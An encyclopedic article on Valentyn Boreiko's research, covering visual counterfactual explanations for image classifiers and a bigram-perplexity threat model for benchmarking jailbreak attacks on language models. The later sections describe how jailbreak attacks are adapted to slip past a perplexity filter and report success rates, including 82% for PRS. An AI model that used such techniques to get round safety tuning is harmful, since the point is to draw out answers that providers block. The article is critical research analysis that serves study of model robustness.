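# Valentyn Boreiko's work on jailbreak threat models and visual counterfactuals

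## Boreiko's research and the concepts behind it

Valentyn Boreiko is a machine learning researcher who did his doctoral work in Matthias Hein's group at the University of Tübingen in Germany. In his early papers, he tried to explain which features an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, has learned to use. He led work on a 2022 technique for this that produces "visual counterfactuals". He later worked on measuring how easily someone can get a chatbot to answer requests it should refuse, and in 2024 he led work on a common set of rules for comparing attacks on language models. Both methods grew out of research on adversarial robustness, the study of how models behave when someone chooses the input to make them fail.

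### Career and publications

Hein holds an endowed chair in machine learning, and the University of Tübingen's *Matthias Hein* page lists his main interests as making machine learning systems robust, safe and explainable. An undated GitHub profile describes Boreiko as a doctoral student at Tübingen who works on combining adversarially robust models with generative ones. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) lists his affiliations as the University of Tübingen and the Tübingen AI Center. The 2025 conference version of that paper is the latest dated evidence of his position. The alumni list on the University of Tübingen's *Prof. Dr. Matthias Hein* page did not name him in August 2026, but this does not show that he is still there. His page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Valentyn Boreiko*, listed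 no dissertation as of February 2026.

Boreiko's publications begin with work on explaining image classifiers. In 2022 Boreiko was first author of the paper on sparse visual counterfactuals and joint first author, with Maximilian Augustin, of a follow-up that produced counterfactuals with diffusion models (image generators). Francesco Croce and Hein co-wrote both. Augustin and Croce were then in Hein's group; Augustin is now at the company Mistral AI and Croce at Aalto University in Finland. Also in 2022, Boreiko published a paper with Philipp Berens and others on explaining how a classifier detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and a workshop paper that ML Anthology's *Boreiko, Valentyn* lists as *Classifiers Should Do Well Even on Their Worst Classes*.

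These explanations are used partly for debugging. A Machine Learning for Science post on the group's work gives the example of a training set in which most dogs are in a forest and most cats are indoors. The classifier may then label an indoor dog as a cat, because the background was the easier cue to learn. Researchers call such a cue a spurious feature. In December 2022, Boreiko released a paper, with Yannic Neuhaus as first author, on a large-scale search for spurious features in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

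Boreiko then turned to finding errors directly, writing three papers with Jan Hendrik Metzen between 2023 and 2024. The papers study systematic errors, which are failures that recur across images sharing a describable set of attributes. One examines image classifiers on rare subgroups. Boreiko led the other two, one of which presents SCROD, a pipeline for finding systematic errors in object detectors.

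Boreiko's work on language models came last. In October 2024 Boreiko and Alexander Panfilov, as equal first authors, posted the jailbreak paper with Václav Voráček, Hein and Jonas Geiping. Panfilov and Geiping work at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the ELLIS Institute, both in Tübingen. The paper was first titled *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, but "realistic" had been changed to "interpretable" by the time it appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. Boreiko also co-authored a second ICML paper that year, on data contamination, which dblp lists with Sebastian Bordt as first author. Every paper in the list has several authors, so the positions in them are shared and may not match what Boreiko would say alone.

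### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For instance, if a classifier correctly labels a photograph "cougar", anyone with access to its internals can compute, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the probability of the label "cheetah". They can then change all the pixels slightly in that direction and repeat the process. After some dozens of rounds, an ordinary classifier labels the picture "cheetah" with high confidence, though a person still sees the same cougar.

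The classifier can become confident that an image shows a cheetah even when nothing in it looks like one. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues ran such a search on an ordinary network, ResNet50, and got high confidence in the new class without any visible feature of that class. The classifier responds to patterns that people do not see or do not care about.

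Adversarial training is the standard countermeasure. Normal training shows the model an image and adjusts the model to make the correct label more probable. Adversarial training first searches the neighbourhood of the image for the altered version on which the model does worst, then trains on that version, still with the correct label. The search usually uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the most damaging direction and moves back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the neighbourhood. In effect, the training minimises the maximum error an attacker can cause within that neighbourhood.

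Robust models are also useful for explanation. When Boreiko and his co-authors repeated their search on adversarially trained networks, the changes that raised confidence in a class were ones a person could recognise as belonging to it. The search is the same computation as an attack, run on a different model, which is why someone interested in explaining classifiers would work in a robustness group.

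### Threat models and distance

Robustness is well defined only relative to a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and may change. Without a limit on changes, the attacker could replace the cougar with a photograph of a cheetah, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. In the jailbreak paper, Boreiko and colleagues also specify what the defender may do, in what environment, and who moves first.

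For images the usual limit is an l_p ball, the set of all images within a fixed distance of a given image, where p sets how distance is measured. If x and y are two images written out as lists of d numbers, each between 0 and 1, their distance is

‖x − y‖_p = (|x₁ − y₁|^p + … + |x_d − y_d|^p)^(1/p).

The choice of p determines which kinds of change count as small. Suppose, for simplicity, that each pixel is a single number. Changing one pixel by 1 turns a black dot white, while changing 100 pixels by 0.01 each adds a faint tint to a small patch. Both changes add up to the same total, but their measured sizes differ unless p is 1.

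| Distance | One pixel changed by 1 | 100 pixels changed by 0.01 each | Largest equal change to 100 pixels on a budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| l_1.5 | 1 | about 0.22 | about 0.046 |
| l_2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For the l_1.5 entry, 0.01 to the power 1.5 is 0.001, a hundred of those add up to 0.1, and 0.1 to the power 2/3 is about 0.22. Under l_1, the distance is the same whether the attacker concentrates the change or spreads it. Under l_2, spreading the change makes the distance ten times smaller in this example, so a search with an l_2 budget tends to make small changes everywhere. Boreiko's counterfactual method uses the l_1.5 distance because it lies between these two.

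An l_2 budget that looks large can allow only a tiny change to each number in an image. A colour image at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers. Spread evenly over all of them, a budget of 2 changes each by about 0.005, just over one step on the 255-step scale that image files use.

A robustness figure is therefore meaningful only if its ball is specified. One of the networks in the counterfactuals paper, adversarially trained against l_2 changes only, classified 57.9% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 45.7% against an attacker with an l_2 budget of 2, and 37.4% against one with an l_1.5 budget of 12.5. After some further training against several distances at once, the l_1.5 figure rose to 40.1% and the l_2 figure fell to 44.6%. Which version of the network is more robust thus depends on the distance used.

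### What a shared threat model made possible

Suppose one team reports that its attack fools a classifier on 60% of images, and another team reports 80% for a different attack. If the second team allowed three times the distance, the two rates don't show which attack is stronger. The attacks can be compared once both teams use the same p, radius and images, and the same is true of defences.

Research on image robustness settled on l_p balls early, and Hein's group did much to make measuring robustness within them routine. In 2020 the group introduced AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks in sequence and needs no manual tuning. According to the news page of the group at the University of Tübingen, the researchers tested it on more than 40 defended models and improved on the original evaluation every time. The defences' developers had used attacks that were too weak and so had overstated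 robustness. In 2021, Croce, Hein and others followed with RobustBench, a benchmark with a public leaderboard and a collection of downloadable models. The jailbreak paper draws on this precedent of agreeing on the rules, attacking as strongly as possible within them, and publishing results that others can compare.

In the jailbreak paper, Boreiko and co-authors credit the accepted threat model with significant progress but remark that it "stymied" work on property-based threat models. An l_p ball is instance-based: it permits any input close to one particular input. A property-based model would permit any input that has some stated property, wherever it lies. The two models can permit very different inputs. For example, if a photograph is shifted sideways by a few pixels, a person sees the same photograph, but the l_p distance may be large because the value at almost every position near an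 edge has changed.

The remark takes up a single sentence, and the paper offers no evidence for it. It seems plausible, since a leaderboard draws effort towards whatever it ranks. Image researchers did study other constraints. Hein's group, for example, built attacks that paste a patch or a frame onto a picture. But those attacks also start with a given picture and limit which part of it may change, so they hardly count against the claim. Hein helped build RobustBench, so the remark comes at least partly from an insider.

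### Jailbreaks, and why text has no obvious ball

Companies that offer language models usually safety-tune them, which means training them further to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is a text input designed to make a safety-tuned model answer a request it should refuse. Boreiko and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as a procedure with a fixed number of steps that turns a malicious request the model should reject into a new text with the same intent, which the model answers. The procedure often queries the model along the way.

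Researchers usually use a second model, called a judge, to decide whether a jailbreak attack has succeeded. The judge reads the request and the response and returns a yes or a no. This can be difficult because a response may sound cooperative but contain nothing harmful, or be harmful but unrelated to the request. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful and relevant answer, so the judge's mistakes make the measured ASR less accurate. Boreiko and co-authors think a perfect judge is currently out of reach. They argue that having one would amount to solving the jailbreak problem itself, presumably because the provider could run it on every response and withhold the harmful ones.

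ASR doesn't measure what the attacker had to do to succeed. Some attacks append a string of gibberish, found by automated search, to the request. Others rewrite the request as a persuasive, readable message. Papers on these attacks report different measures alongside ASR, such as the fluency of the text, the number of queries, the running time, or the length of the prompt. Without a common measure, it is hard to compare what the attacks require.

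A threat model borrowed from images does not work well for jailbreaks. A pixel's value can change by a hundredth, but a language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), which cannot be changed by small fractions. Counting replaced words does not work well either, because "take the tablets with food" and "take the tablets without food" differ by one word and give opposite advice, while a good paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the advice the same. More fundamentally, an adversarial image is meant to look like the original to a person, whereas a jailbreak usually has no original to compare it with, because the attacker writes the whole message and needs to fool only the model. It is therefore not obvious that a defender should care how close a jailbreak is to a starting text.

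Some defenders use filters that reject improbable text, meaning text unlike what people write. An adaptive attack is one optimised with such a defence or constraint taken into account. If a researcher produces gibberish prompts first and switches the filter on afterwards, the filter will catch them, but this only tests it against an attacker who did not know about it. An adaptive attacker discards every candidate that the filter would reject and keeps searching among the rest. The attack may succeed less often than it would without the filter, or the search may take more computation, but the result is a better measure of how well the defence works against a determined attacker.

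### Fixing the permitted inputs, then searching

Both of Boreiko's main methods fix a set of permitted inputs, A, and then search it as thoroughly as the available computation allows. The goal is to find the input x in A that maximizes a score, s(x).

In the image method, A contains all valid pictures within a chosen l_1.5 distance of one photograph, and s is the logarithm of the classifier's probability for a chosen class. The resulting picture is meant for a person to look at. In the language method, A contains all prompts that pass a bigram filter, which checks how common their pairs of adjacent tokens are in a very large body of text. Here s depends on the attack, but it generally tracks how close the model is to complying. This set is not centred on an original prompt; it is a property-based threat model, a kind that, in the authors' view, image research neglected.

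Searching hard matters because a failed search is ambiguous. If the search turns up a prompt that passes the filter and draws out a harmful answer, anyone can check it. When it finds none, the permitted set may contain no such prompt or the search may have been too weak, and the result alone doesn't show which. The 40-odd image defences that AutoAttack re-examined had all looked stronger than they were because earlier searches had been too weak.

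## Counterfactual images that show what a classifier has learned

A visual counterfactual explanation is a photograph changed as little as possible so that a classifier assigns it to a different, chosen class. If the original shows a cougar and the chosen class is "cheetah", comparing the two pictures shows which features the classifier connects with cheetahs. Boreiko and colleagues wanted their counterfactuals to be valid (the classifier is confident of the new class), sparse (little else changes) and realistic. These aims conflict, since a bigger change usually makes the classifier more confident, and much of the method's design is about balancing them.

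### The search and its need for a robust classifier

Let x₀ be the original picture, c the chosen class and p(c | x) the probability that the classifier gives to c for a picture x. The search tries to

maximise log p(c | x) over all x with ‖x − x₀‖_p ≤ ε and every value in x between 0 and 1.

Earlier work instead minimised the classification loss plus λ times the distance from x₀. Boreiko and co-authors preferred a fixed budget ε because λ has no direct meaning, whereas a user can raise ε and watch the picture change.

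The search is also a targeted adversarial attack, so on an ordinary network it finds only noise. On an adversarially trained network, faint noise hardly changes the probability, so the search has to change visible features such as spots. The method therefore explains only robust classifiers, which are less accurate. The robust network in most of the paper's experiments labelled 57.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly, against 76.0% for an ordinary network of the same design. Anyone who finds a flaw this way still has to check whether the networks in use share it.

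### Why the distance is l_1.5

Suppose w_i is the rate at which the log-probability rises as the i-th number in the picture increases. If these rates stayed constant, the best change within the budget would be

δ_i = min{ r_i , (|w_i| / (pμ))^(1/(p−1)) } · sign(w_i),

where r_i is the room left before that number reaches 0 or 1, and μ is a single constant, set so that the change uses up the budget. The exponent 1/(p−1) explains most of what the different distances do. Say the classifier is ten times as sensitive to a pixel on the animal as to one in the background. With p = 2 the exponent is 1, so the animal's pixel changes ten times as much. With p = 1.5 the exponent is 2, and it changes a hundred times as much. Backgrounds contain a great many pixels, so under l_2 their small changes add up to visibly altered scenery.

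As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit. Nearly the whole budget then goes to the few most sensitive pixels, and each one's value changes until it reaches 0 or 1. The l_1 pictures in the paper therefore have isolated dots of unnatural colour, for example on a dung beetle.

In one example, the search turned a Samoyed into a Pomeranian. The average distance from the changes to the dog was 0.04 under l_1, 2.85 under l_1.5 and 77.82 under l_2, and the classifier's confidence in "Pomeranian" was 0.33, 0.94 and 0.99, respectively. This example somewhat overstates the advantage of l_1.5, which beat l_2 only narrowly over 2,048 pictures with outlined objects. In that test, the overlap between the changed area and the object (1 would be perfect) was 0.05 under l_1, 0.38 under l_1.5 and 0.35 under l_2.

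Boreiko and his colleagues also used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from real photographs (lower is better). On their main network, the average FID was 14.8 for l_1.5, 15.5 for l_2 and 22.6 for l_1. On the same network before its extra training against several distances, l_2 did slightly better than l_1.5 (15.6 against 16.4). The case against l_1 is solid, but the advantage of l_1.5 over l_2 depends partly on the network. The choice of 1.5 is a compromise that worked, and nothing in the argument favors it over, say, 1.4.

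### Auto-Frank-Wolfe

Whenever a step of projected gradient descent leaves the ball, the algorithm has to find the nearest permitted image. There is a quick way to do this for l_1 and l_2 but not for l_1.5. Boreiko and co-authors therefore adapted the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an older optimisation method that never leaves the permitted set.

At step t the algorithm computes the gradient at the current picture x_t. It then finds the permitted picture s_t that would be best if the log-probability were linear with that gradient. The formula above gives s_t exactly, and computing it takes little more than sorting the pixel values. The next picture is a blend of the two:

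x_{t+1} = (1 − γ_t) x_t + γ_t s_t.

The permitted set is convex, so any blend of two permitted pictures is also permitted and no projection is necessary. Earlier Frank-Wolfe attacks ignored the 0-to-1 limit in the linear step and clipped the picture afterwards. Handling both limits together gave a small but consistent improvement.

The remaining choice is the step size γ_t. Earlier attacks fixed it or shrank it on a preset schedule, which someone had to tune. Auto-Frank-Wolfe uses γ_t = M / (2 + √t), where M starts at 2 and drops by a quarter whenever checks borrowed from an earlier attack by Hein's group detect that progress has stalled. (The paper's appendix has √(t + 2) in the denominator, which is probably a mistake because it would make the first step larger than 1 and could move the image outside the ball.) With 75 steps, the number used for all the counterfactuals, the method reached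 a higher log-probability than every fixed schedule tested. With 25 or 125 steps it came second. Its main advantage is that it doesn't need retuning when the number of steps changes.

### The user study

Eighteen machine learning researchers, none of whom worked on counterfactuals, looked at the three versions of each of 94 images. They marked which ones looked realistic, which introduced meaningful features of the new class, and which made subtle yet understandable changes.

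| Share of answers | Realistic | Meaningful | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| l_1.5 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| l_2 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

The differences between l_1.5 and l_2 were statistically significant for realism (p = 0.02) and subtlety (p = 0.00005), but not for meaningfulness (p = 0.6). These p-values look too low. A gap of 4.4 points in realism could not reach 0.02 if the test had treated the 94 images, or the 18 people, as the units. The test must have counted well over a thousand answers as independent, although answers from one person or about one picture tend to be similar. The difference in subtlety would probably remain significant under a stricter test, but the difference in realism might not. All the participants were specialists, and the study did not ask them to predict what the classifier would do, a task closer to the purpose of an explanation.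 They judged even the best version realistic in well under half of cases.

### Watermarks and shark cages

The discoveries about ImageNet are stronger evidence for the method than the ratings. When Boreiko and co-authors generated counterfactuals for "Granny Smith", the green apple, shapes like lettering kept appearing. Almost none of the class's training pictures contained text as such, so they suspected watermarks. They checked the 1,300 training pictures by hand and found watermarks on 90, 53 of them from the picture agency iStockphoto.

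They then pasted a simulated iStockphoto watermark onto the test pictures. The table gives the precision and recall for Granny Smith. Precision is the share of pictures the network labels "Granny Smith" that do show one, and recall is the share of Granny Smith pictures that it labels correctly.

| Network | Accuracy, all classes | Precision, Granny Smith | Recall, Granny Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
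| Robust ResNet50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% |

The flaw thus also appeared in two networks that were not used to find it. EfficientNet-B7 had also been trained on a much larger private image collection, and Boreiko and his co-authors take the flaw's appearance in this network as a sign that the collection contains the same watermarks.

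The drop from 90.3% to 53.2% involves few pictures. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 30,000 pictures, 30 of them showing Granny Smiths. If so, the ordinary ResNet50 wrongly labelled 3 pictures Granny Smith before the watermark was added and 22 after. The watermark also made the network misclassify roughly 4,000 more pictures overall, nearly all as something other than Granny Smith. Boreiko and co-authors explain that the watermark's lines resemble features of classes such as "bow" and "safety pin". The association with apples is real, but the watermark alone is seldom enough to produce the Granny Smith label.

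The evidence for the white shark case comes from looking at pictures. Starting from a picture of a coral reef, the search for "tiger shark" produced a shark, while the search for "white shark" produced a grid. Many of the training pictures of white sharks include parts of the cage that protects the photographer. Counterfactuals for "tench", a fish that anglers like to hold up to the camera, sometimes contained human fingers or faces. None of these searches needed a picture of the target class, which is an advantage over methods that highlight the important regions of an existing picture.

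### Extending the method to ordinary classifiers

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) removed the restriction to robust classifiers by using a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. The method adds noise to the original, up to the halfway point of a 200-step process, and the model then removes it step by step. Each of these steps also nudges the picture towards a higher probability of the new class and a smaller l_1 distance from the original. The method rescales both nudges to fixed relative strengths, so the same settings work across images and classifiers.

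With an ordinary classifier, this alone still changed almost nothing visible, because the gradient was too noisy. The method therefore uses a robust network as a helper. It replaces the robust network's gradient with the nearest point in the cone of all directions within 30 degrees of the ordinary classifier's gradient. A small enough step in the resulting direction always raises the ordinary classifier's probability. At the edge of the cone, where most steps presumably land, the direction combines 0.87 units of the ordinary classifier's gradient with 0.5 units at right angles to it, which come from the helper.

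This makes the images less faithful to the classifier. Boreiko and co-authors had argued for working directly on the image because the result then shows the classifier's behaviour without the influence of another model, but the diffusion version depends on two other models. With cones of 15 degrees or less, the pictures often contained no features of the new class, so what a person sees depends substantially on the helper.

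Some evidence suggests that the helper does not determine the result. When Augustin and colleagues swapped one robust helper for another, the pictures changed about as much as they did between random seeds. The lettering for Granny Smith appeared when they explained the robust ResNet50, but not when they used that same ResNet50 as the helper to explain two ordinary networks, Swin and ConvNeXt, so the helper's own flaw did not carry over to those explanations. The method seems more likely to miss a cue than to add a false one. If an ordinary classifier relies on a cue that robust networks don't use, the helper's gradient will not point to it, and the picture may never show it.

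A second study, with 20 researchers and 44 counterfactuals per method, compared the diffusion method with the l_1.5 method on a robust network. Participants found 62.0% of the diffusion images meaningful and 34.7% realistic, compared with 48.4% and 24.6% of the l_1.5 images. They judged slightly more of the l_1.5 images subtle (50.6% against 45.0%). A third method, Blended Diffusion, scored highest on realism (52.2%), but partly because it sometimes left the original almost unchanged, so realism alone is a poor measure of an explanation.

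*Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) applies the same combination of classifier and generator to photographs of the back of the eye and cross-sectional retinal scans. It turns images of healthy retinas into diseased ones and back, to show what a disease classifier responds to.

### A systematic search for spurious features

The watermark and the cages turned up because someone happened to look at those classes. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, including Boreiko, 2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for harmful spurious features, which are cues that trigger a class by themselves when the object is absent. For example, a bird feeder without a bird is enough to trigger "hummingbird".

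They used the robust ResNet50 from the l_1.5 paper. Just before its final decision, this network describes a picture with 2,048 numbers, and the score for a class is a weighted sum of them. For each class, the authors applied principal component analysis to the weighted numbers of its training pictures. This finds the main directions in which the pictures differ, and it splits the class score exactly into one contribution per direction plus a constant:

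score(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant.

One direction for "hummingbird" corresponded to bird feeders, which appear in about 15% of that class's training images. To see what a direction represents, Boreiko and his co-authors started with a plain grey image and changed it within an l_2 budget of 30 to maximise α. This is the same search used for counterfactuals, except that it maximises a different score and doesn't start from a photograph. If the resulting image shows a feeder and no bird, and the network confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, the feature is probably harmful.

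For each class, the authors took the 128 directions with the most variation and kept the ten whose images gave the highest confidence. A person looked at each image alongside the five training pictures that scored highest on that direction and heat maps of where the network responded. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A second person checked the 337 directions the first had marked as spurious, and 322 remained, spread over 233 classes. Other researchers had earlier used looser criteria and listed 630 features in 357 classes, but not the bird feeder.

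The researchers then collected real photographs that contain the feature but not the object. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 features. A network's score is how often it gives a higher class probability to a real picture of the class than to a picture with only the feature, averaged over the 100 classes. A network that ignores the features would score 1.

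The remedy, SpuFix, subtracts the contribution of each known spurious direction from the class score whenever that contribution is positive. It needs no retraining. For other networks, SpuFix uses the direction that varies most closely with the original one over the training pictures.

| Network and training data | Score | Score with SpuFix | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% → 56.8% |
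| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% → 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5, ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% → 87.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L, larger ImageNet-21k first | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0% → 87.0% |

All the networks trained only on ImageNet depend on the features to some extent, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the training set is the main cause. The measured size of the effect depends partly on how the photographs were chosen. They entered the dataset only if at least two of four particular classifiers got them wrong. The robust ResNet50 was one of the four and also ranked the candidates, so its score of 0.630 is partly a result of the selection. SpuFix helps that network and a second robust ResNet50 far more than it helps ordinary networks. For the most accurate ordinary networks, the gain is mostly below 0.01.

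### Which of these choices have lasted

Hardly anyone now searches directly in image space. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes a rapid shift to diffusion models and related generators. The l_1.5 distance did not catch on either. Augustin and co-authors had already returned to l_1 for their diffusion method, where the generator can presumably remove the stray dots. By 2024, researchers had widely adopted LPIPS, a distance that compares images using a neural network's internal features, according to *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024).

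Sparsity is still a goal, but its meaning has changed. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that the field has focused too much on image quality and minimal change. If a face is already on the border between "smiling" and "serious", the smallest change is a faint scatter of pixels, and a clear change to the mouth would explain more. They want few meaningful features to change, however many pixels that takes. The 2026 paper, which has the same first author, drops realism scores and l_p distances from its evaluation. This is largely one group's view, but the argument about faint changes applies to the l_2 pictures that Boreiko and co-authors rejected, and to some degree to any limit on pixel changes.

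Adversarial noise also remains a concern when a generator makes the images, because a realistic-looking picture can still exploit a quirk of one network. The 2025 paper tests for this by training a copy of the classifier from a different random start and checking whether the counterfactual changes the copy's decision as well. In one experiment with faces, the diffusion method DiME changed the classifier's decision in 88.5% of cases, but only 12.4% of those changes carried over to the copy. The paper proposes running the search on a smoothed copy of the classifier, trained partly with an adversary. This is close to Boreiko's original requirement of a robust classifier, except that it applies to the smoothed copy instead of the model under study.

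There is no settled way to evaluate visual counterfactuals. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) complained that evaluation often consisted of inspecting single examples and running small user studies. Much of the evidence above is of this kind. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), there are still no clear guidelines beyond checking validity. The two papers from Bender's group propose a more practical test, which is to retrain the classifier with the counterfactuals and measure how much of its error disappears on pictures where the spurious cue no longer helps.

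This is debugging, the use that Boreiko and co-authors had in mind. The 2026 paper also recovers a feature from *Spurious Features Everywhere*, graffiti as a cue for "freight car", using a different classifier and method, and it finds a new one, rail tracks. Retraining the classifier to rely less on tracks raised its average accuracy across the four combinations of car type and presence of tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%. Before retraining, the classifier had misclassified only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks, so the improvement rests on very few pictures.

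## The N-gram perplexity threat model for jailbreaks

Before the jailbreak paper, researchers had no common basis for ranking attacks on language models. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard set of harmful requests and evaluation tools, counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work. Boreiko and colleagues therefore required every attack's prompts to pass the same filter, which accepts almost all natural text.

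### Building the filter

The filter starts from counts. Boreiko and colleagues counted how often each pair of adjacent tokens, or bigram, occurs in one trillion tokens of Dolma, an open collection of text that includes web pages, Reddit posts and computer code. Let C(a) be the number of times token a occurs, C(a, b) the number of times b comes directly after it, and V the number of different tokens in the vocabulary. The probability that b follows a is then

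P(b | a) = (C(a, b) + 1) / (C(a) + V).

Adding 1 to every count, called add-one smoothing, gives a pair that never occurs in Dolma a small positive probability, about 10⁻⁹ if its first token occurs a billion times. Without smoothing, the pair would have probability zero, and a single new name or typo would give the whole text probability zero.

The filter then looks at eight tokens at a time. Eight tokens x₁ to x₈ contain seven bigrams, and their perplexity is

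PPL = [P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₂) · … · P(x₈ | x₇)]^(−1/7).

If seven bigrams each have probability 1/100, the product of their probabilities is 10⁻¹⁴ and the perplexity is 100. If three of the seven have probability 10⁻⁹ instead, the product falls to 10⁻³⁵ and the perplexity rises to 100,000. The filter rejects a prompt if any window has a perplexity above 38,276, so it rejects this one. One bigram of probability 10⁻⁹ among six ordinary ones gives a perplexity of only 1,000, so one misspelling does not trigger the filter.

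The window moves along the prompt one token at a time, because an average over the whole prompt would hide a short burst of gibberish. Suppose a prompt has 100 bigrams, of which 93 have probability 1/100 and seven in a row have probability 10⁻⁹. The perplexity of the whole prompt is about 309, which looks harmless, but the window that covers the seven unlikely bigrams has a perplexity of one billion.

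Boreiko and colleagues set a deliberately lenient threshold of 38,276 so that the filter accepts 99.9% of natural text. A provider could run such a filter without annoying many customers, so an attack that can't get past it is of limited practical interest. However, a text can pass and still make no sense as a whole, because the filter checks only neighbouring tokens.

Most earlier perplexity filters used a neural language model, which predicts each token from everything before it. Boreiko and colleagues preferred N-gram counts because the resulting score does not depend on any particular language model and anyone can see where it comes from. A bigram filter also takes little computation, since it only looks up numbers in a table. By comparison, NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, a guide to the filters in the company's NeMo Guardrails software, reports that computing perplexity with the neural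 model GPT-2 Large takes about 0.1 seconds per prompt on a GPU and about two seconds on a CPU.

The researchers had a trillion tokens available but used only pairs, because longer sequences did worse. They tested the longer sequences with the software from *Infini-gram* (2024), which builds N-gram models of any length from trillions of tokens, and found that the counts become too sparse. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a common size, there are about a billion possible pairs, so a trillion tokens give roughly a thousand observations per pair on average. There are about 33 trillion possible triples, far more than the corpus has tokens, and many harmless ones never occur in it.

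Smoothing makes this worse. Suppose two tokens occur together 100 times and the same third token follows them 50 times. The third token's true probability in that context is around one half, but the smoothed estimate is 51/32,100, or about 0.0016. This makes an ordinary continuation look improbable and shrinks the difference between it and nonsense.

### The other rules and the benchmark

In addition to the filter, the threat model limits the attacker to a single message, with no earlier conversation to build up to the request. The attacker also can't change the model's safe system prompt (the standing instructions that a provider places before the user's message) or its chat template (the format that marks who wrote what). However, the attacker may use the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Providers of closed models don't release their weights, so the benchmark may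 overstate what an outsider could do to a similar closed model.

Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten open-weight models, using 300 requests from *HarmBench*. Three, PRS, GCG and BEAST, search directly for tokens that make the model comply. The other two, AutoDAN and PAIR, use a language model to write the text. They first ran each attack without the filter, then adapted the attack to search only among prompts that pass the filter.

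| Attack | Family | Average ASR, no filter | Average ASR, adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Token search | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GCG | Token search | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN | Text written by a language model | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| PAIR | Text written by a language model | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| BEAST | Token search | 0.10 | 0.10 |

All ten models date from 2023–24, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. The comparison between the columns is likely to stay useful for longer. The filter, a table of word pairs, cut the success rates of the original, unadapted PRS and GCG attacks to about zero. (The paper prints an average of 0.09 for GCG, but that is the sum of the ten models' rates; their average is about 0.01.) PRS, the strongest attack in the study, lost only seven points once it was adapted to the filter, so testing only unadapted attacks would have greatly overstated the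 filter's protection.

### Are success rates "lower than previously presented"?

Boreiko and colleagues state in their abstract that success rates against modern safety-tuned models are "lower than previously presented". This is believable for four of the five attacks, which succeeded on 10% to 24% of requests with the filter. Without it, the same four succeeded on only 10% to 28%, so the filter accounts for at most four points. Most of any gap from earlier papers must therefore come from other differences, such as newer models, different requests or a stricter judge.

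PRS doesn't fit the claim well. It obtained harmful answers to 82% of requests, on average, while meeting every condition of the threat model. Because an attacker can choose the best attack available, this is the figure that matters for judging how safe the models were. The low average for the other attacks mainly shows that those attacks were poor, at least in this setting.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) later found a similar pattern in *SoK*, which compared defences on Meta's Llama-3-8B. With no added defence, GCG succeeded on 13% of requests and AutoDAN on 2%. X-Teaming, an attack which uses several turns of conversation, succeeded on 91%. The threat model's single-turn rule excludes such attacks, so even the 82% for PRS is not an upper limit on what an attacker could have done.

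The abstract also reports that token search significantly outperforms attacks written by language models. This again depends heavily on PRS. GCG beat AutoDAN by five points after adaptation, and BEAST, also a token search, came last. The boundary between the families isn't firm either, since Wang and colleagues class AutoDAN as an optimisation attack. The benchmark supports the narrower claim that one token search, PRS, was far ahead of every other attack.

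The rates for PAIR and AutoDAN also depend on which model wrote the attack prompts, and here it was one from 2023. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), by Boreiko's co-authors Panfilov and Kassianik and their colleagues, later studied this effect in more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A benchmark that keeps an old attacker and adds newer targets would therefore make model-written attacks look weaker every year. A stronger attacker could change the ranking, and the filter would probably do little to prevent that, since it didn't reduce PAIR's success rate and reduced AutoDAN's by only three points.

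### What the word pairs reveal

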